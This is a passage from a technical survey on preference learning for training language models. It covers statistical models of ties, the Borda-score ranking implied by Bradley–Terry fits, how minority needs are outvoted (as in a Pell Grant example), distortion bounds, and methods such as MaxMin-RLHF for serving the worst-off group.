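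The lead is fragile in any case, because moving 11 tied prompts from A to B would put B ahead by 47 to 46. If the researchers did use list order, DeepSeek's answers benefited from being labelled A. A reward model trained on those winners could learn to reward features of DeepSeek's style that the judges had not preferred.

The 79% figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each rating had been independent and random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance by comparing how many answers each participant accepted with how often those answers had majority support, and found no detectable correlation. But a participant's own acceptance counts towards the majority, so only one of the other two judges had to agree, which would happen 88%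 of the time by chance. The written reasons are better evidence that participants were making real judgments. The point about tie-breaking still holds, because a developer would face many ties whether participants accepted answers thoughtfully or carelessly.

The study is small, and the researchers present it as a diagnostic exercise, not an estimate of Malaysian opinion. With three judges per answer, one person's change of mind can create or remove a tie. The models were supposed to agree, disagree and take a balanced position, but sometimes gave similar, hedged answers, especially on sensitive prompts. This may have made ties more common.

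Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and an ordinary one could still give high scores to two acceptable answers and a low score to a bad one. The loss of second-best answers that they describe is most direct in pipelines that label one answer the winner and treat the others as losers. They argue that training should preserve the whole set of acceptable answers but do not propose an algorithm for this.

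### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to handle ties long before language models existed. The two best-known extensions, by Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970, predict whether A wins, B wins or the two tie, but they make different assumptions about why people call something a tie.

Rao and Kupper assume that judges cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α. For a score gap d = r(A) − r(B), their model is

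P(A beats B) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α)

Davidson instead requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to depend only on their scores, as in Bradley–Terry, and makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Using ν for the overall tendency to tie, this gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A beats B)

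Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when α or ν is zero. Otherwise, ties are most likely between answers with equal scores and become rare as the gap between scores grows.

The choice of model changes the scores. Suppose 30% of annotators choose A, 10% choose B and 60% declare a tie. Discarding the ties leaves three votes for A for every vote for B, which puts their scores 1.10 apart. Davidson's model gives the same gap if ν can adjust to fit this pair. Rao and Kupper's model gives 0.67 if α can adjust in the same way. Counting each tie as half a win for A and half for B gives 0.41.

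*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from who wins, whereas Rao and Kupper's threshold affects both. So discarding declared ties doesn't distort the gap if Davidson's assumptions hold, but inflates it if people have a threshold.

Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what happens under the Rao–Kupper model when an interface forbids ties and indifferent annotators choose at random. If the true gap is d and θ = e^α, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns

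d + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) )

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small, though it still favours the right answer. In the example above, 0.67 shrinks to 0.41. At θ = 5, small gaps shrink by about 44%, but no gap shrinks by more than 0.96 points. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting for this during training, which would let developers reuse old datasets that don't record ties. The correction depends on undecided annotators choosing at random. If they tend to click on the longer answer or the first one, forcing them to choose adds a bias that this formula can't remove.

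### Tests with simulated ties

Chen and colleagues put both three-outcome models into DPO, keeping its usual expression for the score gap d. Training on a pair with a winner still pushes the gap in the winner's favour, while training on a tied pair pulls it towards zero, which keeps the two answers' relative probabilities close to those of the starting model. They set α = log 3 and ν = 1 so that answers with equal scores tie half the time.

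They tested this on translation and summarisation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they used a DPO-trained model to find the closest pair of summaries for each prompt.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced performance at nearly every distance from the starting model. That run counted the slightly higher-scoring answer in each tied pair as a full winner, so the poor result shows the harm done by picking winners in tied pairs. The tie-aware versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model. The experiment did not compare them with counting a tie as half a win for each answer.

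Discarding the tied pairs left the model with extreme and apparently arbitrary preferences between answers of nearly equal quality. On unseen translations at β = 0.1, score gaps for tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 when DPO had trained only on clear pairs, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. A gap of 13 amounts to near-certainty that one answer is better. The Rao–Kupper version was also better at telling clear pairs from tied ones. It correctly identified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied pairs, compared with 87.1% and 33.1% for ordinary DPO.

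Liu, Ge and Zhu also simulated ties, but did so by asking two AI models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, so the labels depended heavily on the model. Because so few ties would have had little effect on training, the researchers built smaller datasets with a higher share of them. The advantage of tie-aware training grew with that share. With Llama's labels and Qwen as the judge, tie-aware training consistently beat ordinary DPO once ties made up more than 20% of the data. With Qwen's labels and Llama as the judge, the results were slightly weaker.

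Liu, Pan and colleagues object that a model of ties is needlessly complicated. They argue that a reward model only has to guide fine-tuning, not predict how often people will call a tie. A model of ties also has an extra parameter to tune, and is harder to extend when annotators can also say "slightly better". They recommend counting a tie as half a win for each response.

The researchers tested their method on labels simulated by a large reward model, keeping the number of training pairs fixed while varying the share of ties. Accuracy barely changed. On a public benchmark, the model based on Gemma scored 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with 25% ties and 82.4% with 75%. The predicted probabilities improved much more, with the loss against the labelling model's probabilities falling from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with 25%. This suggests ties mainly help by curbing overconfidence. Training only on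 ties failed, as expected, because giving every answer the same score minimises the loss.

The two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. With Chen and colleagues' choice of ν = 1, Davidson's formulas simplify to

P(A beats B) = σ(d/2)²

P(tie) = 2 × σ(d/2) × σ(−d/2)

Apart from a constant, the resulting loss is twice the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a gap of d/2, with each tie counted as half a win for each answer. In DPO, the gap is proportional to β, so their Davidson version is equivalent to half-win DPO with β halved. A model of ties can outperform the half-win rule only if it uses a different ν or a different formula, such as Rao and Kupper's.

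### Whether newer methods separate indifference from division

These experiments concern ties in which people are indifferent between answers of similar quality, as does the "Ties" test in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which uses prompts with several correct answers. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. The test is useful for detecting arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, but it does not cover cases where people disagree about which answer is better.

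Some recent methods avoid forcing tied answers into a comparison. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, arrange several answers to a prompt in layers and apply no loss between answers in the same layer. This avoids false winners, but the loss also no longer pushes tied answers towards equal scores, as it does in Chen and colleagues' method. Comparisons with answers in other layers may keep the scores close, but the loss doesn't require this.

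*PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a DPO variant that estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie. Its advantage over ordinary DPO grew from 8.3 percentage points with no artificial ties to 18.5 points when artificial ties made up 30% of the data, with a small dip along the way. On MultiPref, without further training, the method gave the highest tie probability to pairs that annotators tended to call ties, a lower one to pairs on which they split, and the lowest to unanimous pairs. Because divided pairs fall in the middle, a middling value could mean either that people disagree or that they share a weak preference.

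A tie parameter that varies from prompt to prompt could do better. In principle, it could be large where annotators keep declaring ties and small where they choose opposite answers, even if the average scores are equal. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) uses such a parameter to rank language models, in a version of Rao and Kupper's model. It also has a separate outcome for ties in which both answers are bad, which a gap of zero can't distinguish from ties between two good answers.

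For pairs that people have already judged, a developer can tell the two kinds of tie apart without a new model, provided the interface allowed ties and the developer kept each person's label. If all four annotators declared a tie, they were indifferent, and if they split two against two, they disagreed. Merging their labels into a single "tie" loses this distinction. Even the individual labels don't show how much each side cares. Finding that out would take further questions like those in the college admissions example.

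## Strong minority needs outvoted in the college admissions example

A company builds a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college, and trains it on customers' judgments of which answers are more helpful. Most customers come from well-off families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for students from low-income families, because they don't qualify for it. The reward model therefore learns to score answers about the grant lower, and the fine-tuned chatbot mentions it less. This saves wealthy students a little reading, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

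This hypothetical case comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call the customer's income "hidden context" because it affects the labels but the reward model never receives it as input. They suggest that 80% of the customers might be high-income but put no numbers on the benefits, so the utilities below are illustrative. Suppose that adding the grant information to an answer lowers each wealthy student's utility by one unit and raises each poorer student's by ten. Including it then raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But if all the annotators choose the answer they prefer, the answer with the grant information wins with probability 0.2, and the learned score gap is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. A policy that initially mentioned the grant half the time would then mention it 20% of the time at β = 1 and about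 6% at β = 0.5.

The gap would be the same whether the grant were worth 5 units or 500 to each poorer student. Mentioning the grant is better on average whenever that benefit exceeds 4 units, but the labels don't show whether it does.

Real annotators are less consistent than this, which helps the grant answer a little. If each follows the Bradley–Terry model, a student who would lose one unit still picks the grant answer 27% of the time, and a student who would gain ten picks it almost always. The grant answer's win probability rises to 41.5% and the score gap shrinks to −0.34, but it still loses because the poorer students can't pick it more than 100% of the time, however much they need it.

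A chatbot could avoid the dilemma by asking about family income or by mentioning the grant in one line. A reward model could also learn to give higher scores to answers that include the grant information when a prompt mentions a tight budget. The difficulty remains for prompts that give no hint of the student's circumstances.

### Why Bradley–Terry ranks answers by Borda score

With two answers, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. With more than two, it ranks them by Borda score, which is an answer's average win probability against the other candidates. This holds when each answer can receive any score, every pair is compared equally often, and there are enough labels to know the win probabilities exactly.

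Write P(a, b) for the share of annotators who prefer answer a to answer b. Each pair contributes this to the loss:

−P(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

The proof has four steps.

1. At the minimum, the derivative of the total loss with respect to each score is zero. For one pair, the derivative with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b), the predicted win probability minus the actual one.
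2. Adding these up over all of a's rivals, the predicted win probabilities must have the same total as the actual ones. The model can therefore be wrong about individual pairs, but it gets every answer's average right.
3. Now compare each answer with itself too, counting this as half a win. That adds ½ to both totals for every answer, so it doesn't affect the order. The predicted total for a is now F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all candidates c. F is the same function for every answer, and it always increases with t.
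4. An answer with a higher score therefore has a higher total, and so a higher Borda score. The reverse is also true, because F never decreases.

If one answer wins every comparison, no finite scores minimize the loss. Adding a small penalty on large scores fixes this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking still follows the Borda score with the penalty added.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with stating the ranking result in nearly its modern form. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that it also holds for DPO. The higher an answer's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

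The Borda ranking can disagree with the majority as well as with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three answers, whose utilities to three groups of people are as follows:

| | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Answer C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

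A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A has by far the highest average utility. B still gets the highest score because 90% of people prefer it to C. The fitted model scores B about 0.15 points above A, so it predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

### Compromise answers

Nobody in this example ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of the Borda rule, which favours broadly acceptable answers over those with both strong supporters and strong opponents. Critics say the rule rewards blandness.

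Shirali and colleagues illustrate the criticism with summaries of different lengths. A third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and short and long ones at 0. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score.

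The medium summary wins very narrowly, though. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, it beats either rival with probability 50.3%, a score gap of only 0.013. Fine-tuning would hardly favour it unless optimisation were very strong. It is also debatable whether choosing it would be a mistake, since it is the only length that gives everyone something. It also has the highest Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, because each of the other summaries leaves somebody with zero.

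Shirali and colleagues showed that the rankings also diverge on real data. They used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from how often each group chose each response. The Borda ranking put "not too likely" first, although it was no group's favourite, while average utility put "not at all likely" first. The rankings can therefore disagree with realistic proportions, but the example does not show that this harms anyone, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour, not choosing an answer they wanted to receive. The researchers also selected this question from among many.

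### What label majority voting changes

Majority voting on labels turns every win probability into 0 or 1. The proof above still works, except that an answer's total is now the number of rivals it beats by majority, called its Copeland score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fitted scores rank answers by Copeland score.

In the three-answer example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so majority voting puts A first. Majority voting gives the highest score to a Condorcet winner, an answer that wins a majority against each of the others, whenever there is one. But it does so by ignoring the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

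Those margins can change which method picks the better answer. Suppose the 60% group values A at 3.1 instead of 10. Everyone's ranking stays the same, so the labels do too, but A's average utility falls to 1.86, the lowest of the three. Majority voting still puts A first, while ordinary Bradley–Terry puts B first, which is now the right choice. So neither method is reliably closer to average utility. In the college example, neither helps the poorer students, and majority voting makes their position worse because it removes the limit their votes placed on the score gap.

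Xiao and colleagues use the Copeland result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though reward modelling violates most of the conditions that social choice theorists impose on majority voting. They argue that developers usually collect only one label per comparison, so every recorded win probability is 0 or 1. If every pair of candidate answers has exactly one label, ordinary training ranks the answers by Copeland score without an explicit vote. An answer that wins all its comparisons then gets the top score, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

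Some conditions still fail. If one label favours A over B, another B over C and a third C over A, all three answers get equal scores, even though the only label comparing A with B favours A. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money, and recommend majority voting for developers who collect several labels. They prove that majority voting respects unanimous preferences as well as majorities when all annotators give complete rankings.

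This probably explains less of RLHF's success than they suggest, because each pair has only one label, so the majority is just one annotator's choice. In the three-answer example, 60% of people prefer A to each rival, but if different annotators labelled the two comparisons, A would win both only 36% of the time. Real reward models also average over similar prompts, so if 80% of the labels on questions about college costs go against the grant answer, the models will learn something close to that split even with one label per pair.

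### When the Borda ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat each person's utility for an answer as the average utility plus a personal deviation. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, average utility and Borda score rank answers the same way if the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer. Of two answers, the one with the higher average utility is at least as likely as the other to beat any given rival, so it also has the higher Borda score.

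This describes careless mistakes and small differences in taste reasonably well, but not the Pell Grant example. Wealthy students' utility for the grant information is 2.2 units below the average, and poorer students' is 8.8 above it. If the answer without the information is worth zero to everyone, no student's utility for that answer deviates from the average.

Another of their results shows that an answer's Borda score equals the average, across people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking of the candidates. So if one person would be ruined by an answer and another finds it slightly dull, but both rank it last, their opinions count equally.

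In the same paper, Siththaranjan and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a simulation in which candidate answers are numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility to everyone equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, half of people get twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the average utility still equals the number. But the answer numbered 0.9 has a Borda score of 0.5, the same as the answer numbered 0.4, because half the population puts it near the top and half at the bottom. A standard reward model learned scores that closely followed the Borda scores.

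### The case for and against average utility

Giving strong preferences less weight is sometimes good. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Suppose 1% of users would each gain 200 units of utility from answers that insult a rival religion, and everyone else would lose one. The average effect is about +1, so a chatbot that maximised average utility would give the insulting answers, while one that followed the Borda rule would not. Counting intensity would also give people a reason to exaggerate it, although the Borda rule has its own problems with tactical labels, which a later section covers.

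Shirali and colleagues defend average utility on more technical grounds. Adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities doesn't change that person's choices in the Bradley–Terry model, but it can change who counts as worst off. A rule that helps the worst-off person might then lead to different answers for two populations that make identical choices. The researchers prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice.

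That argument measures utility by people's choices. In the model, a difference of one unit means someone chooses the better answer 73% of the time. A careful annotator who nearly always makes the same choice therefore appears to have stronger preferences than a distracted one, even if both care equally. Average utility in this sense isn't necessarily average welfare. A developer might also have good reasons to give more weight to some people, such as those with the most to lose.

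### Why more comparisons would not reveal average utility

Even a developer who is sure that average utility is the right goal can't learn it from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers, A and B, where A is worth zero to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In another, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. If people always choose the answer they prefer, half of each population chooses A and half chooses B. A learning method gets the same data from both populations, so it must give the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one population.

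Random variation in people's choices doesn't remove the problem. In the version of the college example where each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, 41.5% of labels favour the grant answer and its average utility is +1.2. A population in which every student would lose 0.34 units of utility from reading about the grant would produce the same 41.5%. A developer who doesn't know which labels came from the same person could not tell the two populations apart, even with unlimited labels.

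Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with utility. Halpern and colleagues note one exception, a linear relationship. If each extra unit of utility raised the probability of choosing an answer by the same amount, the average utility could be calculated from the share of votes. But the logistic curve flattens out, so an increase from 5 units to 10 barely affects anyone's choices.

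### What else developers could ask

Halpern and colleagues describe several kinds of extra information that would help, including a second comparison from each annotator. This can show whether an even split reflects indifference or two opposed camps, because annotators' choices on two related pairs will be correlated if there are two camps but not if they are indifferent. Under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of an answer, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then optimise average utility, or a rule that gives more weight to the worst off.

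Developers could also show annotators three answers and ask for the best, which also makes preferences almost completely identifiable under suitable assumptions. Another option is to record how long people take to choose, since response times give information about how strong a preference is. This would take almost no extra effort, though a slow response might only mean that the answers were long.

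Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that uses a second label from the same annotator. Write Δ for one person's difference in utility between two answers, and m for its average across people. DPO in effect treats the win probability as σ(m), as if everyone had the average opinion. The corrected version uses

win probability ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × variance of Δ

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The second label makes it possible to estimate the variance, which anonymous single labels do not allow.

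The formula is an approximation that works best when people's utilities are fairly close together. In the college example, m is 1.2 and the variance is 19.4, so the formula gives an impossible win probability of −0.16. The true value is 0.415, and ordinary DPO's approximation is 0.77. Shirali and colleagues prevent numerical failures during training by replacing very small or negative values with a small positive number, but this doesn't make the approximation accurate for a minority with very strong needs.

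They also studied a case with much more information, in which every type of user labels every pair. They found a loss that leads DPO-style training to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they proved that no such loss can use the others. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which requires more computing and storage.

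A simpler approach is to ask for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares regression on people's utilities recovers the average utility, even when the model doesn't know who gave which rating. This works only if the ratings measure utility on a common scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, such as HelpSteer2's, a poorer student can't report that the grant information matters ten times as much to them as the annoyance it causes matters to someone else.

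### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how bad the outcome can be, which the impossibility result does not. It uses a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 5 means users might get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

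They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses answer x over answer y with probability

σ(s × (u(x) − u(y)))

The steepness s describes how consistently people choose the answer they prefer. When s is small, their choices are close to coin flips, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. The paper calls this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

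With one comparison per annotator and many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about s/2 when s is large. Without a KL penalty, Bradley–Terry reward modelling has a distortion of at most D(s) squared. For three values of s, the bounds are:

| Steepness s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry |
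|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The exact worst case for Bradley–Terry is unknown, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always above D(s) and at least about s when s is large. Nash learning from human feedback, covered in a later section, achieves D(s) exactly. Less consistent annotators reduce the potential loss because the logistic curve is nearly straight when s is small, so the share of votes is close to a measure of average utility. Estimating that share precisely takes more labels, but the bounds assume unlimited labels.

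The population behind the lower bound is much like the one in the college example. Suppose 19.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80.3% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. With s = 10, every answer, including the special one, beats any other with probability exactly one half. The special answer's average utility is 0.197, 4.9 times the others' 0.040. But every label is effectively a coin flip, so no method can do better than guess which answer is special.

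A KL limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model can make the distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with s. Most of the comparisons involve answer C, which the starting model almost never gives, so the fitted scores mainly reflect how A and B do against C. B does slightly better than A because a tiny minority loves it, although A is worth far more on average. The KL limit prevents the policy from giving C very often, so the policy favours B, the higher-scoring of the other two answers. This is the opposite of the Pell Grant problem, because the majority loses out to a tiny minority.

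The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. All of these bounds describe worst cases and assume the same steepness for everyone, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They also require utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Some utilities in the college example are negative, which makes a ratio of averages mean little.

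The same analysis applies to public rankings of language models, such as Chatbot Arena's, which fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Another model on the list could in principle be about s times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

### Detecting hidden disagreement in merged labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, tries to detect hidden context instead of recovering average utility. The reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, as in the method that Zhang and colleagues later tested on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, and its loss on each preference pair is

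−log Φ( (μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / √(τ(winner)² + τ(loser)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts the probability of each of ten possible scores. Both use ordinary win-or-lose labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues also used ties and strengths of preference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context in a whole dataset by calculating the explained variance. This is the variance of the mean scores across answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each answer's score distribution. A value of 1 means the answers account for all the variation in scores, and lower values mean more of it comes from something missing from the model's input.

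They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The merged labels used for training don't record which instruction an annotator was following. The version with means and standard deviations had an explained variance of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. For the ten-score version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

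The conflict was partly artificial. In the original data, most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which instruction the annotators had followed. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can detect a large conflict when the prompt doesn't reveal the instruction, but it is weaker evidence of how much hidden context ordinary datasets contain.

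Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the predicted distributions for risk-averse scoring, giving each answer a score near the bottom of its distribution. A helpful but harmful answer tends to have a wide distribution, because the two instructions pull its score in opposite directions, so its risk-averse score is low. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the risk-averse reward models preferred the harmful answer less often than a standard model did, but they were about two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness on ordinary requests. The researchers did not fine-tune a chatbot with these scores.

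Risk-averse scoring, though a sensible response to possible harm, could make the Pell Grant problem worse. If leaving out the grant is worth zero to everyone, only the value of mentioning it varies widely between students, so risk aversion lowers that answer's score further. If we instead describe poorer students as losing ten units when the chatbot leaves the grant out, the value of leaving it out is what varies widely, and risk aversion favours mentioning the grant. The labels are the same under both descriptions, so a developer would need to know something about the students to choose between them.

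## Training experiments with majority and minority groups

Researchers have studied how training handles disagreement like that in the college admissions example by using labels from groups that they knew, or had arranged, to differ. In an early example, *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that one reward model must misfit some groups, demonstrated this with simulated annotators, and proposed training the policy for whichever group it serves worst. Their language models are several generations old, so the experiments are better evidence of the mechanism than of how a current assistant would behave.

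### How far a pooled score is from each group

Suppose group u supplies a share η of the labels. The pooled win probability is the average of the groups' win probabilities, weighted by their shares, so with two groups

distance from group u to the pooled value = (1 − η) × distance between the groups

A group that supplies 20% of the labels is therefore four times as far from the pooled value as the group that supplies 80%. In the college example, the pooled probability that the grant answer wins is 0.8 away from the poorer students' opinion and 0.2 from the wealthy students'.

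Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a theorem about reward models. They assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the answer, and that no answer's feature vector is longer than D. The parameters of the pooled reward model then differ from those of group u's own model by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where, for two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. From this they derive a minimum for what they call the alignment gap. That is how much worse the trained policy does, by the group's own reward, than a policy trained for that group alone. The minimum rises as the group gets smaller or more distinctive, and it grows with 1/β², so stronger optimisation makes it larger.

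The theorem covers less than the label "impossibility result" suggests. With three or more groups, ε is positive only if some other group is further from group u than from any remaining group. If two minorities share the same opinions, ε is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the majority outvotes them both. The alignment gap also compares the shared policy with one made for a single group. When groups want incompatible answers, every shared policy falls short of that standard, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues propose. The theorem doesn't settle how to divide this loss between groups.

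### Finding the groups and serving the worst-off one

Their fix starts by finding the groups. The developer needs to know which annotator gave each label, but nothing else about the annotators. The developer picks a number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and alternates between two steps. This is a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard way of fitting several models to data when nobody knows which model each data point belongs to.

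1. For each annotator and each reward model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to that annotator's labels. Assign the annotator to the model with the largest product.
2. Retrain each reward model, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, on the labels of the annotators assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator has labelled ten pairs, and one model gives each of those labels a probability of 0.7 while another gives each 0.4. The products are 0.028 and 0.0001, so the annotator clearly belongs with the first model. With only one label per annotator, the assignment would be little better than a guess.

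Once the groups are stable, the policy is trained to maximise

the lowest average score that any group's reward model gives to the policy's answers, minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In each round, the algorithm calculates every group's average score under the current policy, then takes one reinforcement learning step to raise the lowest one. *MPO* (2025), a later method for mixing models aligned to different preferences, relates this to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' scores. Serving the worst-off group amounts to using whichever weights make that sum lowest, regardless of each group's share of the population.

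### What happened to the majority and the minority

In a small test with GPT-2, Chakraborty and colleagues assigned 80% of the labels to a group that wanted positive film reviews and 20% to a group that wanted short ones. A sentiment classifier supplied the majority's labels, and a length comparison supplied the minority's. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the repaired method produced positive, short ones.

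This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short, and neither group cared about what the other wanted. If indifferent annotators choose at random, the more positive of two equally long reviews wins 90% of the time, a score gap of 2.20. The shorter of two equally positive reviews wins 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. The pooled labels therefore still favoured brevity, but much more weakly than they favoured positive sentiment.

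The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a different written preference for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues tested three pairs of groups and varied how many annotators came from each group. For one pair, they measured how often the reward model predicted each group's labels. They also measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preference, chose the fine-tuned model's answer over the original model's. The win rates below are averages over the three pairs.

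| Training | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Worst-off group first | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

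Most of the damage to the reward model occurs when the ratio of majority to minority goes from 1:1 to 2:1. At 2:1, the model predicts the minority's labels slightly less accurately than a coin flip. At 10:1, fine-tuning produces answers that the minority likes less than the original model's. The majority gains almost nothing from the minority's loss.

Comparing the repair with the 10:1 row may overstate its benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data they clustered as evenly split between the groups. Group B gains about twelve points over the 10:1 row, but only about four over ordinary training on an even split. Balancing the groups in the data accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement over 10:1, although a developer can only do that after working out who belongs to which group.

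The figures are also noisy. Each pair of groups was tested on 50 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about seven percentage points. Group B did best under the repair in all three pairs, which is more persuasive than any single win rate. The clustering assigned every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds, but these annotators were GPT-4 following one written instruction, which is much more consistent than a person.

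### Who counts as worst off

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so raising every score from one group's reward model by the same amount makes that group look better off and may cause the algorithm to switch to another group. Shirali and colleagues raised this problem in defending average utility, and the algorithm, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, has no step for putting the groups on a common scale.

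In the college example, the value assigned to leaving out the grant decides the outcome, as it did for risk-averse scoring. If leaving it out is worth zero to everyone, the policy that is best for the worst-off group never mentions the grant. If leaving it out counts as a loss for poorer students, the best policy mentions the grant 91% of the time (ignoring the KL penalty).

One solution is to measure each group's gain over the starting model. But when two groups want opposite things, they can't both gain, so the policy stays at the starting model. A group of careless annotators causes a different problem because its labels are close to random, so its reward model learns small score gaps. The group's measured gains will then be small whatever the policy does, and the algorithm may keep prioritizing the group for that reason alone.

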